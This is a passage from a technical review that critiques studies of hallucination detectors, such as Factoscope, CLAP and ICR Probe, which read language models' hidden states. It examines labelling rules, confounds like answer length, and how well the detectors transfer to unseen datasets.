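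Even the simple probes scored above 0.8 on all four question datasets but only 0.61 to 0.65 on the reworded statements. This is what one would expect if large differences in wording made the task easier, although questions and statements differ in other ways too.

### Rules that compare words

Factoscope labels an answer by its first word. For "The film titled The Shining was directed by", an answer that begins with "Stanley" counts as factual, even if the model was about to write "Stanley Donen", while "the American director Stanley Kubrick" counts as wrong. Factoscope gives the example of a model that completes a prompt about the director of *The Beekeeper* with "a man who has been in the film industry for a long time", and treats this as non-factual, although it is vague rather than false. The model predicts its next word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so a detector can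 easily read from that state that the next word will be "a". Factoscope's prompts are written to draw out direct answers, which should make such cases rarer, but the paper doesn't report how many remain.

He and colleagues removed one obvious cue by selecting equal numbers of factual and non-factual outputs within each relation, such as film and director. Otherwise, if a model got 90% of birthplaces right and 20% of book authors, a detector could do well by recognising which kind of question it was reading. The fame of the film or person can still help the detector. The researchers also wrote several phrasings of the prompt for each relation and split the data 80 to 20, but they don't say whether all phrasings of one fact stayed on the same side of the split.

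CLAP's rule for trivia compares whole answers. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. Suresh and colleagues do not say which version they used, but a common one is

F = 2m / (a + r)

where m is the number of shared words, a the number of words in the answer and r the number in the reference. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra" has nine words and scores 2/10 = 0.2, which is below the cut-off of 0.3. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six words or more counts as a hallucination.

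Suppose a model names every capital city correctly, answering half the questions in one word and the other half in a nine-word sentence. The rule marks the nine-word answers as hallucinations. A detector that only counts words then has an AUROC of 1.0, although every answer is true.

Something like this may have happened with Vicuna-7B. The word-overlap rule labeled 42.7% of Llama-7B's greedy answers to the TriviaQA test questions as hallucinations, and 85.4% of Vicuna's. It would be surprising if fine-tuning Llama into Vicuna had erased three quarters of its trivia knowledge. A habit of answering in full sentences would also raise the measured rate. Detectors did much better on Vicuna too, where a linear probe on the last layer reached 0.940, against 0.820 on Llama-7B. Vicuna does seem somewhat less accurate, because its error rate was also higher on StrategyQA (57.1% against 40.0%), where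 the label depends only on the final yes or no. Suresh and colleagues could settle the question by reporting the AUROC of answer length alone.

The rule's 96% agreement with human labels comes from earlier work, and agreement depends on how a particular model phrases its answers.

The sampled answers in the CLAP study have a related problem, because drawing tokens at random produces more unusual answers, and these are more often wrong. Of Llama-7B's sampled TriviaQA answers, 76.9% counted as hallucinations. Predictive entropy, which uses no labels and no hidden states, averaged 0.690 on this model's greedy answers and 0.843 on its sampled ones. On the sampled TriviaQA answers it scored 0.880, and CLAP scored 0.912. A detector can therefore do well on this test largely by measuring how unlikely an answer's wording is.

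### Why more inputs give a cue more room

A single-layer probe can also pick up length or style, but an all-layer classifier has more places to find them. Suppose a number in a middle layer tracks whether an answer is false, and a number in an early layer tracks the answer's length. Each averages 0 for correct answers and 1 for hallucinated ones. Within each group, both have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently.

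| Detector | AUROC where length is a cue | AUROC where length is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the middle layer | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Linear classifier on both layers | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The classifier on both layers gives the two numbers equal weight because they are equally useful in training. It beats the probe by 8 points, and the whole gain comes from answer length. On data where hallucinated answers are not longer than correct ones, the early layer adds only noise and the classifier falls below the probe. Testing only on the original dataset would make the gain look like a benefit of reading more layers.

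A classifier that reads every token can detect an answer's length even more easily. Salehmohamed and colleagues store the hidden states of each answer in 96 token slots and fill the unused slots with zeros. A 10-token answer leaves 86 empty slots at each of the 32 layers, and a transformer can count them unless a mask hides them. The paper does not mention a mask. Their simplest detector averages over all layers and slots. If that average includes the zeros, the result for a 10-token answer is about a tenth of what it would be over the real tokens alone, and for a 40-token answer about four tenths. The paper does not report answer lengths, so it is unknown whether length is related to the label in this dataset.

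### Refusals

Suresh and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination because they want to detect answers that are factually correct. Refusals are easy to recognise from their wording, so this choice could inflate a detector's score. If a share r of the hallucinated answers are refusals and no correct answer is, a detector that recognises refusals and nothing else ranks them above every correct answer and ties on the rest:

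AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

With r = 0.2, the result is 0.6.

To check for this, Suresh and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "don't know", "cannot" and "unable". These phrases appeared in at most 37.7% of answers, in the StrategyQA training set for Llama-3.1-8B. They call this figure an over-estimate because the model also uses these words when it reasons. For example, one answer argues that a traveller in Dante's *Inferno* "cannot" pass through the circle of lust to find Saladin.

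The test results suggest that refusals explain very little of CLAP's performance. Refusal phrases appeared in 22.1% of Llama-3.1's greedy test answers on StrategyQA, and 26.9% of the answers were hallucinations. If every answer with such a phrase had been a refusal, refusals would have made up 82% of the hallucinations (r = 0.82), and a classifier that only detected the phrases would have had an AUROC of 0.91. CLAP scored 0.500. On TriviaQA, the phrases appeared in at most 0.9% of any model's greedy test answers, which could add about half a point to CLAP's AUROC.

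How a study labels refusals matters more when someone compares studies. Salehmohamed and colleagues include some questions that the passage doesn't answer, and their rule-based label counts refusing to answer these as correct. So "I don't know" can be labeled a hallucination in one dataset and correct in another.

The classifiers could also use whether a question is answerable as a cue. If Llama-2-7B always made up an answer to unanswerable questions, and these produced half of all hallucinations, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.75 just by recognising that a passage lacks the answer. This ability is useful, but it concerns the question rather than what the model wrote. Salehmohamed and colleagues do not report results for answerable questions separately.

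### Verdicts from another model

The SQuAD study builds labels from three automatic signals but trains its detectors on only the third. The rule-based label first looks for a reference answer inside the model's answer, then checks whether the two have a similarity of at least 0.72 according to a sentence-embedding model. For unanswerable questions, it looks for refusal phrases. Because the label searches for the reference as a string of characters, a reference of "12" would match an answer of "1912". The third signal is a verdict from Mistral-7B, which reads the passage, the question and the answer and decides whether the passage fully supports the answer.

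Salehmohamed and colleagues do not say how often the rule-based label and the verdict disagree, but their baselines give a hint. Similarity scores, apparently between answers and references, had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42 on the test set. Treating low similarity as the sign of a hallucination raises this to only 0.58 to 0.59. They take this as evidence that hidden states contain information that text matching misses. It may also mean that Mistral's verdicts have little to do with whether an answer agrees with the reference, in which case a detector trained on them could be learning patterns in Mistral's judgments. Unanswerable questions, which have no reference, probably also lower the reversed AUROC.

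The labels for ICR Probe are harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues write that the labels come from annotated hallucination datasets, which fits HaluEval. But SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA supply questions and reference answers, so some rule must have been used to compare the model's answers with the references, and the paper does not state it. The rule matters in cases like the question about the official name of a draft that Thomas E. O'Donnell opposed. The model answered "The Vietnam War draft" and the reference is "Conscription in the United States". The paper treats the answer as a hallucination, though readers could reasonably disagree.

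### Controls

A probe that reads only the question shows how much of a score comes from question difficulty. In the figures Bhatnagar and colleagues report for their single-layer detector on TriviaQA, the question alone accounts for about 85% of the improvement over guessing. Factoscope and *HalluTracer* read every layer but, by design, use only the prompt, so their scores cannot separate a hard question from a false answer. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Salehmohamed and colleagues ran a question-only probe.

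Comparing only answers to the same question controls for question difficulty more directly, and ACT-ViT did well when Sharma and colleagues tested it this way. It could still have relied on answer length, because right and wrong answers to the same question can differ in length.

Matching the lengths of correct and hallucinated answers would prevent a classifier from using length to tell them apart. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Salehmohamed and colleagues matched lengths, and the main CLAP experiments did not either. Factoscope does not need this control because it judges before the answer exists.

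Human labels are also rare. Azaria and Mitchell used them, but for a probe that reads a single layer. Alvi and colleagues checked the quality of the translations in MultiHaluDet's data, but not whether the answers were true. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest having people validate the cases where their labels disagree, but leave this to future work.

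## Performance on datasets the classifier has not seen

A classifier may look accurate on its training dataset because it has learned to recognise long answers or hard questions instead of hallucinations. Researchers usually check for this by testing it on data from another source. Several groups whose classifiers read every layer claim their clearest advantage on this test, even where their gain on the training dataset is small.

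The size of the change varies a great deal between studies:

- A new relation from the same source: researchers might train on prompts about film directors and birthplaces and test on prompts about book authors, with the same prompt style and labelling rule.
- A new question-answering dataset: they might train on TriviaQA and test on Natural Questions. Both ask for facts, but different people wrote the questions, and the labelling rules may differ.
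- A new kind of task: they might train on trivia and test on multiple-choice exams, reasoning problems or summaries.

Papers call all of these tests of generalisation, so a good result on one says little about the others.

### Ways of measuring the loss

Some papers report how far a detector's score falls between the training dataset and a new one, and others report only the score on the new dataset. A detector whose score falls less can still score lower on the new dataset than one whose score falls more.

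| Detector | AUROC on the training dataset | AUROC on a new dataset | Fall in points | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 | 33% |
| Q | 0.75 | 0.72 | 3 | 12% |

Detector P's performance drops much more on the new dataset, so more of what it learned was specific to its training data. But it is still the better detector on that dataset.

A lower score on a new dataset can also mean that the dataset is harder. Suppose a detector scores 0.90 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.70 on a new one, but training it on the new dataset raises the second score only to 0.73. Then only 3 of the 20 points lost are due to the lack of suitable training data. Averaging over every pair of datasets removes this problem, because each dataset is then used for training as often as for testing.

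Percentages add another ambiguity. A drop from 0.80 to 0.72 is 8 points but 10% of the original score.

AUROC also does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount, whereas accuracy at a fixed cut-off can. If every answer in the new dataset gets a hallucination score 0.3 higher than it would have in the old one, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a system with a fixed cut-off will flag far more answers.

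### Earlier evidence from single-layer probes

Azaria and Mitchell always tested SAPLMA on a topic missing from its training data, so its first results measured transfer to a new topic. Its accuracy was lower on sentences that OPT-6.7b generated.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on the exact words of the answer. The probes worked well on the datasets they were trained on but mostly failed to transfer to others. When they did transfer, they often did no better than a simple score computed from the model's output probabilities, which needs no training. They transferred best between tasks that require similar skills. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a language model has several signals for truth, tied to different skills, rather than one universal signal.

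If the signal for hallucination differs between tasks, reading more layers solves only part of the problem. A classifier trained on trivia may detect the signal for trivia more reliably, but its training data still contains no examples of the signal for arithmetic.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* later raised similar doubts by changing the wording of true and false statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding typos. The hidden states separated true from false less well as the wording became less like the model's pre-training text.

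### Semantic entropy probes

The papers on ICR Probe and CLAP both compare transfer with semantic entropy probes, which Kossen, Han and colleagues proposed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). These probes read hidden states, but they learn from a different label. For each training question, the method

1. samples several answers from the language model;
2. groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the share p(c) of each group c;
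3. computes the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c);
4. trains a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy is high.

If all ten sampled answers are "Canberra", the entropy is 0. If eight are "Canberra" and two are "Sydney", it is 0.50, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. After training, the probe estimates the entropy from a single answer, so the model doesn't have to generate ten. But the probe will tend to miss errors that the model makes consistently, because ten identical wrong answers also have an entropy of 0.

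This method needs no reference answers, so someone moving to a new dataset could sample answers there and train a new probe. Training the probe on one dataset and testing it on another therefore does not measure the method's main practical advantage.

### New relations and topics

He et al. trained Factoscope with one relation left out of the data, then tested it on that relation. They repeated this for three relations (book and author, celebrity and country, and athlete and country) on six language models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three relations. The classes are balanced, so guessing scores 50%.

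| Language model | Factoscope | Single-layer baseline | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 85.4 | 82.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 88.4 | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.4 | 66.3 | 78.3 |
| StableLM-7B | 67.3 | 56.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 87.3 | 79.6 | 75.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 87.2 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average, relation left out | 83.3 | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| Average, main experiment | 97.5 | 84.7 | 84.4 |

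These averages come from the individual results, because three of the baseline averages printed in the paper don't match those results. The three are 75.0 for SAPLMA on Vicuna-7B and, for the other baseline, 76.3 on Llama-2-13B and 81.8 on GPT2-XL.

Factoscope's accuracy fell the most, by about 14 points compared with about 9 for SAPLMA, but it still finished 8 points ahead. It beat both baselines in only 10 of the 18 combinations of model and relation, and its accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 97.9%. The single-layer baseline was even less stable. On books and authors with StableLM, it was right only 33.3% of the time, which means the pattern it had learned from other relations mostly predicted the wrong label.

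He et al. suggest that Factoscope did badly on StableLM because it has fewer layers, which made the similarity between successive predictions unstable. That may be part of the reason, but Factoscope also did worse than a baseline on two of the three relations with GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers.

Leaving out one relation is also a mild test. When the athletes' countries are left out, the training data still include the countries of celebrities and cities, so the detector has been trained on many prompts whose answer is a country. Factoscope also classifies a new prompt by its nearest neighbour in a set of labelled examples. The paper does not say whether this set contained examples of the omitted relation. If it did, Factoscope used labelled examples of that relation that the baselines did not have.

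*HD-NDEs* includes a similar test with topics instead of relations. Li and colleagues trained each detector on the reworded statements about companies, scientific facts and cities, and tested it on inventions, using Vicuna-13B. The table compares the results with those of detectors trained on inventions, to show how much performance drops when the training data doesn't cover the test topic.

| Detector | AUROC, trained on inventions | AUROC, trained on the other topics | Fall in points |
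|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.693 | 0.654 | 3.9 |
| MIND | 0.712 | 0.676 | 3.6 |
| Probe@Exact | 0.702 | 0.694 | 0.8 |
| Neural ODE | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.8 |
| Neural CDE | 0.812 | 0.801 | 1.1 |
| Neural SDE | 0.859 | 0.843 | 1.6 |

The detectors based on differential equations keep a lead of 10 to 15 points over Probe@Exact, the best of the probes. This lead cannot come from reading more layers, since these detectors read only one. Probe@Exact's AUROC fell as little as the neural ODE's and less than that of the other two versions, although Li and colleagues say that their detectors lose less than all three probes. With about 500 test statements, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 2 points, so the falls of 0.8 to 1.6 points could be noise.

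The small losses are weaker evidence that the detectors generalize to new topics than they seem. The three training topics contain 1,610 statements, compared with 500 for inventions, and the extra data may have offset part of the loss. GPT-4o also wrote the opposite statements in the same way for every topic, so if a detector has learned to react to words such as "doesn't", that cue works for inventions as well as for cities.

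### ICR Probe on four question datasets

Zhang and colleagues trained ICR Probe on each of their four datasets and tested it on the other three. AUROC was at least 0.66 in all 12 transfers. They report that average AUROC dropped by 8.61% from the training dataset to the new ones, compared with 10.18% for SAPLMA and 11.67% for semantic entropy probes.

They don't give the formula, so the falls could be points of AUROC or shares of the original score. They also don't name the language model used in the test. The table uses the main results to work out the average AUROC on new datasets under each reading, for each of the three language models the test could have used. The lower figure in each range treats the falls as points, and the higher one treats them as shares. The last column is length-normalised entropy, an uncertainty score that learns nothing from labelled answers, so it has no training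 to carry over to new datasets.

| Language model | ICR Probe | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy probe | Length-normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.739–0.754 | 0.679–0.701 | 0.559–0.597 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690–0.710 | 0.666–0.689 | 0.557–0.595 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.678–0.698 | 0.641–0.667 | 0.589–0.624 | 0.632 |

The ambiguity matters little, because on either reading ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA grows by only 0.9 to 1.6 points when both are tested on a new dataset. Most of the lead on Gemma-2, about 4.4 points, was already present on the training datasets.

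On Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, a transferred SAPLMA would do no better than length-normalised entropy, which needs no training. Orgad and colleagues found something similar for their own probes. ICR Probe would beat the entropy score by 3 to 5 points on Gemma-2 and roughly match it on Qwen2.5. A user with no labelled answers from the new domain might therefore gain little by using either detector instead.

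The semantic entropy probes score lowest, but they were already weak on their own training datasets. On Gemma-2 they averaged 0.676 on those datasets, with a good result only on TriviaQA (0.783).

The four datasets are also fairly similar. All of them ask short factual questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA both draw on Wikipedia, and the question-answering part of HaluEval builds its examples from HotpotQA. If Zhang and colleagues used that part, HaluEval and HotpotQA differ more in how the answers are produced than in the questions.

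The transfer results for PoP and the May DRIFT add little evidence about performance on unseen datasets. Badu's figures for PoP combine transfer to other language models with transfer to other datasets. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report inconsistent scores for the May DRIFT, so it is hard to say how much its performance fell.

### CLAP against rules for choosing a layer

The CLAP paper most directly compares reading one layer with reading many. Suresh and colleagues used TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database: the country of a city, the birth date of a player and the cast of a film. They trained on each dataset and tested on each of the others, which gives 20 pairs.

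They compared CLAP with logistic regressions trained separately on every layer. A system with one probe per layer needs a rule for combining or choosing among them, and they tried four:

- use the probe on the last layer;
- use the probe that did best on validation data from the training dataset;
- for each answer, use the probe that is most confident;
- let all the probes vote.

The first two rules read one layer, while the confidence rule and the vote, like CLAP, need the hidden states of every layer. The table shows how much higher CLAP's AUROC was than each alternative's, in percent, averaged over the 20 pairs.

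| CLAP's gain over | Llama-7B | Alpaca-7B | Vicuna-7B | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4.9 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Best layer on validation data | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 3.6 | −1.6 |
| Most confident layer | 4.9 | 1.1 | −1.8 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| Vote of all layers | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 45.2 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 25.1 | 15.1 |

These gains must be relative. If 45.2 were points, the semantic entropy probe on Llama-7B could score at most 0.548 even if CLAP were perfect. A relative gain of 45.2% would put the probe at 0.5 if CLAP averaged 0.726, and lower if CLAP averaged less. The probe was therefore probably close to guessing, so beating it is not much of an achievement.

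CLAP's gain over the layer chosen on validation data is more informative. It ranges from −1.6% to 3.6% and averages 1.4%, which is less than one point at an AUROC of 0.65. Against the best of the four rules for each language model, CLAP gains 1.7%, 0.9%, −1.8%, 1.4% and −2.2%, which averages zero. This comparison slightly understates CLAP's gain because the best rule is picked after seeing the results, but it shows how small the difference is.

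The same table gives some evidence that a layer chosen on one dataset remains useful on others. On four of the five language models, CLAP's lead over the validated layer is smaller than its lead over the last layer, so the layer chosen on the old dataset still did better than the last layer on the new ones. Alpaca was the exception, by a small margin. This is some evidence against one argument for reading every layer, that the best layer for trivia may be the wrong one for other questions.

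The average over 20 pairs also mixes different tests. In six pairs, the detector is trained on one Wikidata relation and tested on another, which resembles the Factoscope test. Two pairs are between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the other 12 are between a question dataset and a Wikidata relation. Suresh and colleagues left out StrategyQA, which would have shown whether a detector trained on factual recall works on reasoning.

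### From trivia to cities

The averages do not include AUROC, but Suresh and colleagues report it for two of the dataset pairs in an ablation on Llama-7B. They trained detectors on TriviaQA or Natural Questions and tested them on the city questions from Wikidata. The table repeats the scores on the training datasets for comparison, and the standard deviations are over three training runs.

| Detector | TriviaQA | TriviaQA to cities | Natural Questions | Natural Questions to cities |
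|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value across layers | 0.774 | 0.509 ± 0.028 | 0.829 | 0.518 ± 0.025 |
| All layers projected to 256, then joined | 0.826 | 0.568 ± 0.015 | 0.869 | 0.544 ± 0.018 |
| All layers joined, no projection | 0.831 | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 0.871 | 0.539 ± 0.007 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 0.818 | 0.544 ± 0.013 | 0.858 | 0.528 ± 0.022 |
| CLAP, two encoder layers | 0.820 | 0.574 ± 0.010 | 0.866 | 0.558 ± 0.026 |

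Every detector in the table reads all 32 layers and performs close to chance on the cities dataset. CLAP keeps about 23% of its advantage over chance when trained on TriviaQA and tested on cities, and about 16% when trained on Natural Questions. An AUROC of 0.57 is nearly useless for checking answers about cities.

Suresh and colleagues say that CLAP gives significant gains here over joining the layers at a similar number of parameters. The gain is 0.6 points when training on TriviaQA and 1.4 when training on Natural Questions, both within one standard deviation of CLAP's own runs. The unprojected version, a plain linear classifier on all the layers, scores about the same as CLAP when trained on TriviaQA (0.575 against 0.574). This ablation was the main evidence that CLAP's attention step helps on new data, and it does not support the claim well. The choice between one encoder layer and two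 made a larger difference (3 points) than the choice between attention and joining.

The ablation does not include a single-layer probe, so it doesn't show whether reading one layer would have done better or worse on the cities.

### One layer on four datasets, and ACT-ViT

The January DRIFT is a useful comparison because it transfers to new datasets while reading only one layer. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained it on each of four datasets and tested it on the others. The datasets were TriviaQA, an open version of Natural Questions, WebQuestions (questions about named people, places and things) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on professional subjects). In this test the classifier always read layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, because tuning the layer on the new dataset would have meant that dataset was no longer unseen.

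Most transfers gave an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. The highest scores may not reflect true transfer, because the test also included a detector trained on data from all four datasets, including the one it was tested on. The question-only detector never exceeded 0.873 in the main results, even when it was trained and tested on the same dataset using the best layer, so the 0.88 probably came from the combined detector.

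The lower ends of these ranges are closer to the scores of semantic entropy, an untrained method. On the same model and datasets, it scored between 0.741 and 0.807 without any labelled answers, though it requires sampling several answers to each question.

Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude from the combined detector's strong results that it learned features that do not depend on the dataset. But a network with millions of parameters could instead have learned a separate rule for each dataset. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth would distinguish these explanations.

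A detector that reads only the question can transfer to other datasets because it can learn to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, and obscure topics are hard in every dataset.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues report that ACT-ViT has strong zero-shot performance, meaning that it works well on datasets it was not trained on. Part of this result may be explained by training on several language models at once, which does not require reading every layer.

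The evidence is weakest for new kinds of task. Of the datasets in these tests, MMLU-Pro comes closest to one, because its questions are multiple-choice rather than free-answer. But the detector tested on it reads only one layer, and the reported ranges don't show which transfers involved MMLU-Pro.

### Two explanations for better transfer

All-layer detectors have a small advantage on new datasets in some of these tests. He et al. and Zhang et al. attribute this advantage to the kind of features the detectors use. A raw hidden state contains a lot of information about the topic of the text, so a probe can learn patterns that hold for art but not for science. The rank of the chosen token or the size of the update at each layer contains much less information about the topic, so a classifier trained on such summaries would have fewer topic-specific patterns to learn.

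Two results support this. He and colleagues improved accuracy on the omitted relations by adding the ranks and the top-k features to the activation maps on GPT2-XL. ICR Probe lost slightly less performance than SAPLMA. Zhang and colleagues also report that the average ICR score at each layer of Qwen2.5 follows nearly the same curve on all four datasets, and they conclude that the scores reflect the model rather than the data.

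But that curve averages over all the answers, while a classifier relies on the difference between correct and hallucinated ones. Suppose that at one layer the average score is 0.30 on two datasets. On the first, hallucinated answers average 0.35 and correct ones 0.25, and on the second these averages are swapped. The curves would match at that layer, but a classifier trained on the layer's scores from the first dataset would rank the answers in the second backwards.

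ICR Probe is also a much smaller classifier than SAPLMA, so it is less able to memorise quirks of its training set, whichever layers it reads. A strongly regularised linear probe on one layer might narrow the gap for the same reason.

The other explanation is that the test sets resemble the training sets. Detectors lost little performance on the reworded statements, where GPT-4o had made the false statements for every topic in the same way, and on the four question datasets, which contain similar questions. They lost nearly all of it between trivia and the Wikidata cities. This fits Orgad and colleagues' conclusion that transfer depends on how much the tasks have in common.

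Similarity between the training and test data probably explains more of the variation, since the loss ranged from about 1 to 33 points depending on the data, while all-layer detectors rarely gained more than a few points over a single-layer probe on the same transfer. Factoscope gained more, but it differs from its baselines in much more than the number of layers. The published tests cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the detectors that failed on the city questions all read raw hidden states. Running ICR Probe or TriLens on those questions, alongside a tuned single-layer probe, would show whether detectors that read summaries work where those that read raw states fail.
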